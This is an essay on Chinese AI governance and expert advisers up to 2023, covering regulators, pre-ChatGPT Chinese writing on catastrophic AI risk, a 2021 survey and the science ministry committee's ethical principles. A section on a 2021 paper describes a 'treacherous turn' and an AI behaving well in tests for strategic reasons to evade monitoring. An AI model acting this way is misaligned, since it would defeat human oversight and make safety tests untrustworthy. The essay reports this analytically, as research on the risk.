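# Chinese AI safety experts and China's international engagement in 2023

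## Chinese AI policy and its expert advisers up to 2023

In the autumn of 2023 Chinese scientists and officials took part in two meetings in Britain on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In October several of China's best-known computer scientists met Western colleagues at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire, and signed a joint warning about extreme risks. In early November Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a declaration alongside the United States and the European Union. Many of the Chinese participants came from a few bodies that already had ties abroad: an advisory committee of the science ministry, Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a small social enterprise called Concordia AI.

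Both meetings dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, up to human extinction. Such harm could result from misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a pathogen, or from loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Privacy violations, biased decisions and political censorship are separate concerns, and governments can regulate them heavily without addressing catastrophic risk.

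In diplomacy, a track two dialogue is between private experts from different countries. In a track 1.5 dialogue, officials join the experts but act unofficially. Neither binds a government, so participants can try out ideas that they could not raise in a negotiation. Ditchley Park was a track two meeting of scientists, while Bletchley Park was an official summit. The distinction is less clear in practice because some of the Chinese scientists also advised ministries.

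### Who makes the rules

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of AI policy, and government bodies work out most of the detail. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, traces the origins of China's first AI rules. Sheehan found little sign that Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, had managed the drafting. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for these rules, and many provisions originated with think tanks and academics. The provisions with a known academic origin are firmer evidence than the lack of credit in state media, since outsiders do not see the Party's internal papers.

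The State Council, roughly a cabinet, heads the government. Several bodies below it compete for influence over AI, and up to 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator with powers over online content, data security and privacy, was winning. According to Sheehan, the CAC would get a subject onto the agenda of the Party's Central Committee, draft the rules with help from experts at other ministries' institutes, and then bring those ministries in as co-signatories, which gave them a stake in enforcement. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was a regular co-signatory, and its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, worked closely with the CAC.

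The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees research and innovation. It had a large part in the national AI plan of 2017, and in 2019 it created the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the Governance Expert Committee), which drew up ethical principles. MOST led the delegation to Bletchley Park in 2023, but it had signed neither of the first two sets of binding AI rules, so experts with influence at the ministry had less influence at the agency that wrote the law. Sheehan thought the ministry might become more influential as regulators turned from online content to the underlying technology, and because the Party reportedly planned to house a new science and technology commission there.

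### How academics get a hearing

Scholars have the most influence before officials have settled on a response to a problem. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world creates a problem, and the outlook of Xi and the Party determines how officials understand it. Academics, companies and journalists then argue over what to do, and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. Proposals often return to earlier layers before they become law.

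*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) details a good example, the protection of food delivery riders. Chinese sociologists had studied the algorithms that set riders' routes and delivery times. In 2020, a magazine article that drew on their research spread widely online and turned the public against the delivery companies. Within a year, the outcry had led to provisions on workers' pay and rest in a regulation that the CAC had conceived to control online news. Companies also tried to influence the same regulators. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, succeeded in replacing the alarming word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis", a term it had promoted.

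Chinese academics also have less competition for influence than their American counterparts. Technology executives dominate much of the AI debate in the United States, whereas in China they are less eager and less able to do so, and academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, according to Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, also treat academics as a main channel for policy ideas and for knowledge from abroad. The institutions that Sheehan singled out in 2023 included Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), whose reports drew lessons for China from the regulation of algorithms elsewhere. Chinese policy analysts had also hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it took so long that China had to regulate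 first. Foreign ideas could therefore reach Chinese policy well before 2023, although advisers had to stay within political limits the Party set.

### From the 2017 plan to the generative AI rules

Four documents mark out the period.

| Date | Document | Issued by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | State Council | Research, industry and a timetable for later laws |
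| December 2021 | Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator | Systems that choose what users see, and related uses such as work scheduling |
| November 2022 | Provisions on deep synthesis | CAC, MIIT and the police ministry | Text, images, sound and video that AI generates or alters |
| July 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | CAC, with MOST and the state planning commission among the co-signatories | Public services such as chatbots |

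The State Council's 2017 AI plan is mostly about growth. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, the plan aims for China to keep pace with the leading countries in 2020 and to become the world's primary AI innovation centre in 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It schedules the first ethical norms for 2020 and the first laws for 2025. The dangers it lists include job losses, invasions of privacy, and problems for law, ethics and international relations. Its closest reference to loss of control is the odd phrase "robot alienation", which appears in a list of problems for countries to study together.

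The same passage commits China to taking an active part in global AI governance. So the Chinese state wanted a place in international talks six years before the Bletchley Park summit, and any credit given to the scientists for its attendance in 2023 should take that into account.

China's binding AI rules began with the Party's concern about news apps. In 2017 it turned against Toutiao, a ByteDance app whose algorithm chose news stories for each reader, because such apps weakened the Party's control over what the public read. The regulation that followed in 2021 requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to fit official values. It also gives users the right to turn off recommendations. Its most lasting innovation was the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies must describe certain algorithms and file a security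 self-assessment. The deep synthesis rules were a response to alarm over face-swap videos. They ban fake news, require labels on synthetic content, and require users to register under their real names.

The CAC and its partners signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules technically covered ChatGPT, but the drafters had deepfakes in mind, and labeling, which works for doctored videos, does little about a chatbot's false statements. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft for generative AI that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that no large language model could meet. Scholars and companies debated the draft in public, and the final version, issued in July, dropped the requirement.

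Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from the summer of 2023, lists other concessions. Developers no longer had to retrain a model within three months of someone reporting banned content, and research not open to the public seemed to fall outside the rules. Concordia AI interprets the signatures of MOST and the planning commission as a sign of greater interest in development. Singer and colleagues link the softer rules to the Party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

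None of these rules was about catastrophic risk. Concordia AI concluded that the July 2023 measures did not address extreme risks such as losing control of advanced systems. Its judgment carries some weight because it promotes AI safety work in China and had every reason to look for official concern. It thought the registry and the security assessments could be used to address such risks later. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng, a member of Concordia AI's staff, explains that a regulator worried about biological weapons could add a test for them to the self-assessment that developers already have to complete.

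Some experts were ahead of the regulators. In June 2023 the State Council announced work on a general AI law, and in August a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own model law. It would require developers of the riskiest systems to get a government permit by showing, among other things, that they could prevent loss of control. Concordia AI cautioned that the academy was not a key influence on AI policy. Ng said in 2024 that a senior official of the national legislature seemed to prefer existing rules and local trials to an immediate law.

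The official position has since changed, though the law has changed little. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examine a framework that two bodies under the CAC issued in September 2025. It covers the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and proposes "circuit breakers" against loss of control. But the framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer still see control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding rules.

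### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so people reading these documents in English depend on the translator's choice between them. For example, DigiChina translates the 2017 plan's section heading 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系 as establishing an "AI security supervision and evaluation system". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), instead uses "safety supervision and evaluation systems for AI".

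The first translation is likely to make English readers think of hackers and state secrets, while the second is likely to make them think of tests for dangerous behaviour. The section covers both, opening with national security and the protection of secrets and then turning to methods for testing how complex, uncertain and interpretable AI systems are, so each translation is correct but incomplete.

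The Party uses *anquan* in a broader sense. Hellström's *Security*, an entry in a dictionary of Party language, explains that state security includes political security, cultural security and social stability. For years Chinese leaders repeated that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, although the phrase sounds like a promise to prevent loss of control.

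There is disagreement about how much Chinese and Western uses of the term "AI safety" have in common. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns Western researchers against taking Chinese "AI safety" commitments at face value. It cites a 2025 Chinese standard that lists 31 safety and security risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". A set of sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. These documents are good evidence of what companies must do to get a chatbot approved. They are less relevant to what a Chinese computer scientist means when he signs an English statement about human extinction, because the subject of that statement is clear however "safety" is translated. In official texts, the specific harms named are a better guide to meaning than the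 word "safety".

### What would show that earlier ties mattered

By mid-2023, China had detailed rules for AI content but no binding rule aimed at catastrophic risks. Some Chinese academics had good access to parts of the government. How much their earlier foreign ties contributed to what happened that autumn depends on which ties existed before 2023 and who used them that year.

The reasons for Chinese participation may also differ between the two meetings. A scientist can sign a letter because a colleague abroad asks him to, but sending a vice minister is a government decision, and the government had its own motives. Sheehan points out that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being shut out of international rule-making, and that the Bletchley declaration placed no new requirements on those who signed it. Britain had concluded that China needed to be there, as Singer and colleagues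 report, and invited it despite considerable controversy.

The presence of the same people at an earlier dialogue and at a 2023 meeting is therefore weak evidence that the earlier ties mattered. China has a limited number of senior AI scientists with good English and official standing, and organisers with no earlier contacts might well have invited much the same people. Stronger evidence would be an invitation passed through an old contact, a participant's account of how one meeting led to the next, or wording from an expert document that later appeared in a government one. Signs that Beijing had decided to attend before any of the experts became involved would suggest that the ties mattered less.

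## Chinese writing on catastrophic AI risk before ChatGPT

Years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese readers could find warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Many of the early warnings came from abroad. In June 2014, *Where Is Robot "Evolution" Stuck?* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2014) reported that the physicist Stephen Hawking had told an American television programme that AI could become a "real danger" in the not too distant future. In January 2015, the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay about superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every respect). A Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on WeChat.

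The essay annoyed at least one specialist. In *Singularity Theory*, a column for the China Computer Federation's magazine, Wang (2015) asked whether such ideas were science or junk science and complained of hand-drawn charts without real data. Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, thought a researcher in the field ought to answer readers who had been asking whether humanity could now only wait to die.

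Three foreign books made the argument at greater length. CITIC Press published a Chinese edition of *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2015. Zhejiang Education Publishing House published *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, in 2018, and CITIC Press published *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in 2020. The California institute where Yudkowsky worked also had a Chinese version of his *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) on its website. Yudkowsky argued that hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose, so the worry was that someone would do it by mistake, wrongly believing that they understood AI.

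Public interest grew after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. That July, the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui printed a round table, *AI: Sprinting for Originality While Applying the Ethical "Brakes"* (2017), in which two humanities scholars argued with two natural scientists. In Wenhui's second instalment (2017), an engineer asked about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's recent prediction in Beijing that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu Hai, one of the humanities scholars, answered that machines had intelligence but no consciousness, and trusted future generations not to let their own creation destroy them.

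Other experts were equally reassuring. *How Will "Strong AI" Change the World?*, an article in People's Tribune, said that existing machines could get out of control only in the way that aircraft or dams can. At a SELF public science forum in 2018, Liu Feng compared some of the fears about AI to those of the man in a Chinese proverb who worried that the sky would fall. The Chinese public was therefore familiar with the idea of an AI catastrophe, but these experts mostly brought it up to dismiss it.

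### Should anyone build strong AI?

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), took the idea seriously early on. In January 2015, a month before the translation of Urban's essay appeared, he published an article in *China Reading Weekly* asking whether humans could build a "superbrain". According to the newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to matching the human brain by copying it in hardware or simulation. Machines could then run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve themselves. He hoped a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether "angels or devils" would arrive.

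Three years later Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the Computer Federation's magazine against trying to build strong AI. Chinese authors generally use "strong AI" for a system with human-level general intelligence, and often assume that it would also be conscious. According to *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), Zhou argued that recent progress had all come from weak AI, which handles one kind of task at a time. He added that mainstream researchers had never made strong AI their goal and, given the worries about it, should not start.

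This prohibition would have disrupted little research, since by Zhou's account hardly anyone was doing the work he wanted them to avoid. It also depended on a clear boundary between the two kinds of research. Large language models have since blurred that boundary, because developers obtained fairly general abilities by scaling up systems that only predicted text.

Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not confine itself to weak AI, because nothing could stop the evolution of intelligence and great scientific questions, such as the nature of consciousness, were still unanswered. Although he argued for going ahead in 2018, he later put his name to a paper on catastrophic risk and to a call for a pause.

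Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, worried about more immediate problems. In 2018 he wrote that existing methods were flawed and that real AI was still far away. In a 2022 speech, which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, yet "we have already lost control" of rudimentary ones. He was referring to neural networks that nobody could fully explain or steer, and he cited biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He then dismissed the risk of people misusing AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

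### The 2021 paper on strong AI

The most detailed of these texts is the 2021 paper by Liu and six colleagues, including Huang and Gao Wen, another senior Peking University computer scientist. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through an advisory project on AI that would be *anquan* and under China's own control, so the paper was part of a state programme that was also about technological self-reliance.

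Liu and colleagues began by distinguishing strong AI, a single system that could perform every kind of intelligent behaviour, from weak AI. They thought better weak AI algorithms alone would never produce strong AI. They expected it to come from machines modelled closely on the brain, and thought the necessary brain research might take about twenty years.

They trace the risks to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient and doctors cannot tell which facts it relied on, they can judge it only by its statistical record. They also cannot rule out that something has interfered with its purpose.
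- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket failed because a number had more digits than its hardware could handle, and a false assumption in trading software contributed to a stock market crash on Wall Street. Hackers could also attack strong AI once it was in wide use.
- **Autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.** People would design the first version of the system, but it could then write the rules for its own evolution. Each version would improve the next one faster, until the system was beyond human understanding.

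Liu and colleagues assess these risks by looking at a system's abilities, motives and behaviour. They place the turning point in ability at the moment when computers can design intelligence without people. On motives, they borrow Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI is under human control, but nobody can be sure that it will keep obeying once it has surpassed people and become conscious. On behaviour, they compare people and strong AI to an employer and an agent. The agent can adapt its strategy to what it knows, so good conduct in early tests does not show that it will be reliable later.

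The proposed remedies start at the research stage, where scientists should work on the mathematics of deep learning and on models based on the human brain to make AI easier to interpret. They should limit a system's permitted actions with explicit rules, monitor what it does, and interrupt it if it starts acting against the right values. They should also agree on standards for model design, training methods, data and safety.

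Once strong AI is in use, developers would have to guard against human errors and misuse, and would also have to choose the system's motives in advance. Liu and colleagues take four ways of doing so from Bostrom:

| Method | What developers would do | Difficulty that Liu and colleagues raise |
|---|---|---|
| Direct specification | Write down rules or goals | "Harm" is hard to define, and an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles |
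| Domesticity | Give the AI modest ambitions, so that it limits its own actions | None given |
| Augmentation | Start with a well-meaning agent and make it more intelligent | Its motives may change as its abilities grow |
| Indirect normativity | Give the AI a procedure for working out the right standards | None given |

They also want to load human values into the AI. One route is an evolutionary algorithm, which generates rules at random and discards those that score badly. But human values evolved over a very long time, and the authors concede that copying that process might require simulating a whole brain. They end by calling for international cooperation and for training more specialists. An "intelligence explosion", they write, would by default lead to certain disaster, but they propose that humanity design a controlled explosion rather than stop developing AI.

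Liu and colleagues describe the risks better than they address them. Monitoring an AI's behaviour, one of their main remedies, is much less useful if a strong AI can behave well in tests for strategic reasons. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds further confusion. For example, Liu and colleagues name autonomous consciousness as a source of danger and then recommend research that would help AI develop human-like consciousness. It also roughly matches their three sources of risk to categories that Western researchers already used: assurance (being able to understand and check a system), robustness, and specification (giving it the right goals).

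The paper seems to have had little effect on other researchers. Liu and colleagues wrote that Chinese academics and companies mostly focused on developing AI and seldom paid attention to the safety of strong AI. The journal's website shows nearly 24,000 visits to the paper but no citations. The visit count covers several years after ChatGPT's release, and the citation count may well be incomplete.

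### What the philosophers feared

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further than most of the computer scientists. *The Bostrom of China?*, a 2018 issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI, summarises a long essay in which Zhao separates near-term dangers from a distant one. The near-term dangers are unemployment, AI weapons, people's estrangement from one another, and the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars. The distant one is superintelligence, which Zhao regards as a threat to human existence.

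Zhao sets out several conditions for surviving it. Energy must be practically unlimited, for instance through very efficient solar power, so that people and machines don't have to compete for it. Engineers should build in a kind of bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to change its own programming. Technical measures are not enough, so the world also needs a new politics based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea that Zhao has developed into a theory of a world order that includes everyone.

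The bomb is the weakest of these proposals, because a machine intelligent enough to be an existential threat might disarm it or achieve its goals without changing its own program. *Tianxia* is more distinctive, because it attributes the danger partly to rivalry between states and because Zhao did not take it from the Western literature on AI. The Commercial Press published his short book on the subject in 2022, and Xuejian Zhou reviewed it in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

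Other scholars described the same danger but drew calmer conclusions. In *Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Han, a philosopher at Peking University, wrote that superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even destroy humans. Han remained optimistic, arguing that people also improve their own intellects as they invent and upgrade machines. In the Marxist article *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021), Yuan argued that the risk comes from how people apply AI, and that this depends on the mode of production. On that view, there is little reason to study AI systems themselves for signs of danger.

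Few people abroad knew of this work. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, although a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China. Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* says that hardly any of the Chinese philosophers' discussions had reached Western-language media. Many of the worries it describes, such as the loss of free will and of purpose in life, fall short of extinction.

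### Zeng Yi's survey

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who studies brain-inspired AI, tried to find out how common such views were. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports on an anonymous 13-question online survey that ran from 18 May to 14 July 2021. The team circulated it through WeChat and other channels, received 1,049 responses, and discarded 17 as invalid.

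Of the remaining 1,032 people, 14% were AI scholars and 15% worked in technical AI research and development. A further 27% came from other natural sciences, 5% from the humanities and social sciences, and 38% from other occupations. The sample included 63 people with honours from BAAI or one of three Chinese professional societies. Huang took part in the early discussions and helped contact these organisations. In the survey, "strong AI" meant both human-level AI and superintelligence.

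| Statement | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Humans are willing to live in harmony with strong AI | 69% | 76% |
| Strong AI can live in harmony with humans | 69% | 69% |

If everyone answered both of the first two questions, at least 45% of the sample saw an existential risk and still wanted strong AI. Many respondents presumably thought the risk small, distant or manageable, but the published results do not show how likely they thought a disaster was. When Zeng and Sun asked for descriptions of the risks in their own words, respondents most often mentioned problems that would follow from losing control of strong AI. People outside AI were more likely than AI specialists to see an existential risk. Support for development was lowest among scholars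 in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%.

The survey's respondents were disproportionately technical and may have taken part because the subject interested them, so these figures do not measure Chinese public opinion. Zeng and Sun's conclusion that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts did is also doubtful. They base it on the 89% who chose some date up to and including "after 2120", but that total includes everyone who gave a date, so it cannot be compared with a foreign estimate of the year by which strong AI would be 90% likely.

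The survey has one advantage over later work because it records what people thought before ChatGPT, when, as Zeng and Sun point out, few people in China were discussing strong AI. But they did not publish the results until March 2023, so the figures cannot have influenced the earlier debate.

### Home-grown or imported

Singer and colleagues' work supports two different accounts of where Chinese concern came from. They say it began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. But they also treat the China AI Safety and Development Association, which some of those scientists helped launch in 2025, as an example of "international-borne ideas" spreading to another political system.

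Most of the arguments in these texts seem to have come from abroad. Thirteen of the 23 references in the paper by Liu and colleagues are to works in Chinese, but these mainly deal with whether strong AI is possible or with other matters. Liu and colleagues rely on Bostrom, whom they cite five times, for the idea that a superintelligence could turn on its makers and for ways to prevent this. They cite the English editions of both Bostrom and Tegmark, so they needed neither a translator nor a meeting with either man.

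Chinese writers' interest in catastrophic AI risk depended less on foreigners than their arguments did. Huang came to the subject through his work on brain-like computers and was writing about it in 2015, somewhat earlier than the date Singer and colleagues give. Bostrom's book had been out in English for some months by then, so Huang may have known of it, but his hopeful article did not copy Bostrom's warning. Zhao's political remedy and Zhang's complaints about neural networks also drew on their own earlier work.

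Before ChatGPT, research on catastrophic AI risk was marginal in China, but public discussion was less so. A translated essay on superintelligence circulated on WeChat in 2015, when very few Chinese computer scientists worked on the problem. The binding AI rules that China issued before ChatGPT did not address it either. In 2021, the science ministry's committee called for AI to remain under human control, but only as one of its ethical norms.

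*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it unlikely that Chinese experts talk about AI risk mainly to reassure foreigners, because most of the statements it collects were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. The paper suggests it is more plausible that some experts, especially those whose interest is recent and limited, want to be seen among the world's farsighted scientists. The views of people who were writing about the subject before 2023 therefore deserve extra weight, because doing so brought them little attention abroad.

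### Who reappeared in 2023

Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. In May of that year, Zeng signed the statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in July he briefed the United Nations Security Council.

Several of the most prominent Chinese participants in the later talks had not written any of the texts described here. They include Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua computer scientist who became one of the main conveners of the dialogues that began at Ditchley Park, and his colleague Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's committee.

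Some of the foreign authors later became organisers. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute ran the campaign for the pause letter that Huang signed, and Russell was one of the conveners at Ditchley Park. Chinese scientists could therefore have known the two men's arguments from books before dealing with them in person. In the other direction, Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, helped translate the 2021 paper by Huang, Gao and their co-authors into English.

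## The science ministry's AI governance committee

Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi, two of the scientists who took strong AI seriously before ChatGPT, sat on MOST's Governance Expert Committee. Its seven members wrote two sets of national ethical guidelines for AI, and several of them later worked with foreign experts on catastrophic risk.

### Creation and membership

The Governance Expert Committee grew out of the 2017 AI plan. MOST's meeting that November to launch the plan produced a Promotion Office, with representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, and a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee, made up mostly of senior scientists and engineers. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists Xue Lan as a member. One of the advisory committee's industry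 members described its job as guiding the government on AI, particularly on developing the industry. The Governance Expert Committee was to study the legal, ethical and social questions.

Sources disagree about when the committee began. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates it to February 2019, while *Translation* (2019), by the Washington think tank New America, says that MOST established it in March. The Promotion Office may have approved the committee at its annual work conference on 15 February, with the members starting work in March. This would explain both dates, but it is a guess.

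According to the official introduction to the 2019 principles, the Promotion Office set up the committee. Most other accounts, including *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), credit MOST. Huang, the paper's second author, is a committee member. The two versions are compatible, since the office came out of a MOST meeting. Neither of the committee's two documents specifies who picks the members or how long they serve.

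New America names all seven members. The chair was Xue, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. Four others came from universities and research institutes: Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang of Peking University, Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law. The other two worked for companies, Zhou Bowen for the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi for the facial recognition software maker Megvii. None was listed as a government official, although CGTN called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government".

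Xue described the committee's mandate as researching policy recommendations and identifying areas for international cooperation. The official introduction also gives promoting global AI governance as one reason for creating it. In March 2019, the science minister, Wang Zhigang, told journalists that China would work more with other countries on AI research and on the social and ethical problems AI raised (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2019). Meeting foreign experts was therefore part of the members' job from the start, which makes it harder to see their later contacts abroad as the work of scientists acting independently of the state.

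### The eight principles of 2019

The committee's main task for 2019 was to write the principles. It collected suggestions online, held several rounds of expert discussion and consulted outside parties. The investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. The committee published the principles on 17 June, within about four months of its creation.

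| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness | AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values, and nobody should abuse it |
| Fairness and justice | Developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products |
| Inclusion and sharing | AI should be green, narrow regional gaps and help disadvantaged groups, without data monopolies |
| Respect for privacy | People should be able to know how others use their data, and to withdraw consent |
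| Safety and controllability | Systems should become more transparent, explainable, robust and easy to audit |
| Shared responsibility | Developers and users should be accountable, and should tell people about risks |
| Open collaboration | Countries should work towards a common framework while respecting one another's practices |
| Agile governance | Regulators should find and fix problems quickly and prepare for more advanced AI |

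Much of this could have appeared in a Western document of the same period. Wu and colleagues report that researchers at BAAI compared more than 20 sets of AI principles from various organisations and found that privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness kept recurring. All five appear here. The emphasis on regional gaps is more characteristic of Chinese policy, and the condition about respecting each country's practices protects China from having to adopt anyone else's rules.

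The passage closest to catastrophic risk comes at the end of the eighth principle. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders it as "Continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". In the Chinese text, the word for "future" describes the AI rather than the risks, so a more literal translation is "the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future". This makes it a little clearer that the clause refers to systems that did not yet exist. It does not name any of the risks or assign the research to anyone. Huang, who had been writing about superhuman machines since 2015, is an obvious candidate for having suggested the clause, but there is no public record of who did.

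At the launch, Xue also spoke about data privacy, machine ethics, safety and deepfakes, according to *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, a China Daily report (Zhang, 2019). Li Renhan said that "AI is not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". Zeng pointed out that some 40 countries and international organisations had already issued guidelines, and said it was crucial for China to join the conversation.

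The committee also wanted foreigners to read the principles. China Daily published the committee's English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the same day. It includes a promise to support the United Nations' sustainable development goals, while the Chinese text mentions sustainable development but not the UN. It also adds a line about engaging many stakeholders, a stock phrase in international discussions of internet policy.

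The principles had no legal force and set no penalties. In 2020, a year after they were published, their chief author, Xue, said that more AI companies had issued internal policies based on them, according to *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* (Dou, 2020), a report for the business news service Yicai Global. Xue was assessing his own committee's work, and the report does not name any of the companies. He also thought that companies still collected too much personal data. SCMP's *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China's AI leadership ambitions* quotes him at the same Shanghai conference as saying that regulations on the ownership and use of data needed improvement.

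### The ethical norms of 2021

On 25 September 2021 the committee published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, which turned the principles into 25 articles. Xue said in an interview for Tsinghua that the committee released them at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference in Beijing, to get the most attention. He argued that norms were needed because small problems, if ignored, could build up until society turned against the technology and stopped its development.

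The norms contain six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones, divided among the people who manage, develop, supply and use AI. According to the Chinese text on MOST's website, managers should monitor risks and set up early warning systems. Researchers should review their own work and refrain from unethical projects. Suppliers should prepare for emergencies and be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in a system, while users should report security holes and gaps in the law.

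One of the six basic requirements is that AI be controllable and trustworthy. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), renders the last sentence of this requirement as "Ensure that AI is always under human control." The sentence before it gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it at any time and to halt the system. These are mostly consumer rights, and an ordinary app could satisfy them by letting users turn it off.

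The final sentence goes further because it applies to every AI system. It could refer to machines that escape human direction, if read alongside the 2021 paper on strong AI that Huang co-wrote. But the norms contain nothing on how to keep control of a system that resists, or how to test whether a system would resist. They also include a clause against underestimating or exaggerating ethical risks. The text is compatible with concern about loss of control, but it is poor evidence that the committee as a whole shared that concern.

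CSET notes that the document contains no means of enforcement and no punishments, and the OECD lists it as non-binding in its database of AI policies. The committee kept the right to interpret the norms and guide their implementation, but it could not require anyone to follow its guidance. The norms left companies, universities and government departments free to write their own more detailed rules.

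Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, compared three Chinese approaches to AI governance. The CAC was writing binding rules for algorithms, and the industry ministry's think tank was developing tests and certificates for AI systems. MOST had the lightest approach, which relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves, though it was encouraging leading technology companies to set up ethics committees. Sheehan thought this light approach conflicted with the government's growing willingness to intervene, which could weaken MOST's efforts.

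### The wording in later official texts

The committee's 2019 principles repeated Xi's call, in a 2018 speech that Sheehan cites, for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. "Safe and controllable" also appears among the principles in China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, but the phrase could just as easily have come from Xi as from the committee.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023, repeats the sentence on human control in the same Chinese words as the 2021 norms. It then calls for AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, using the same four terms in the same order as the 2019 principles. It also adopts the phrase "agile governance". Given this overlap, the Initiative probably draws on the committee's texts or on a ministry paper based on them.

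This is some of the better evidence that expert language reached the top of the government before the Bletchley Park summit. It is still an inference, because the Initiative does not credit the committee. Even if officials did take the sentence from the committee, the experts may not have persuaded anyone. Officials may have reused it because it was already approved and unlikely to draw objections.

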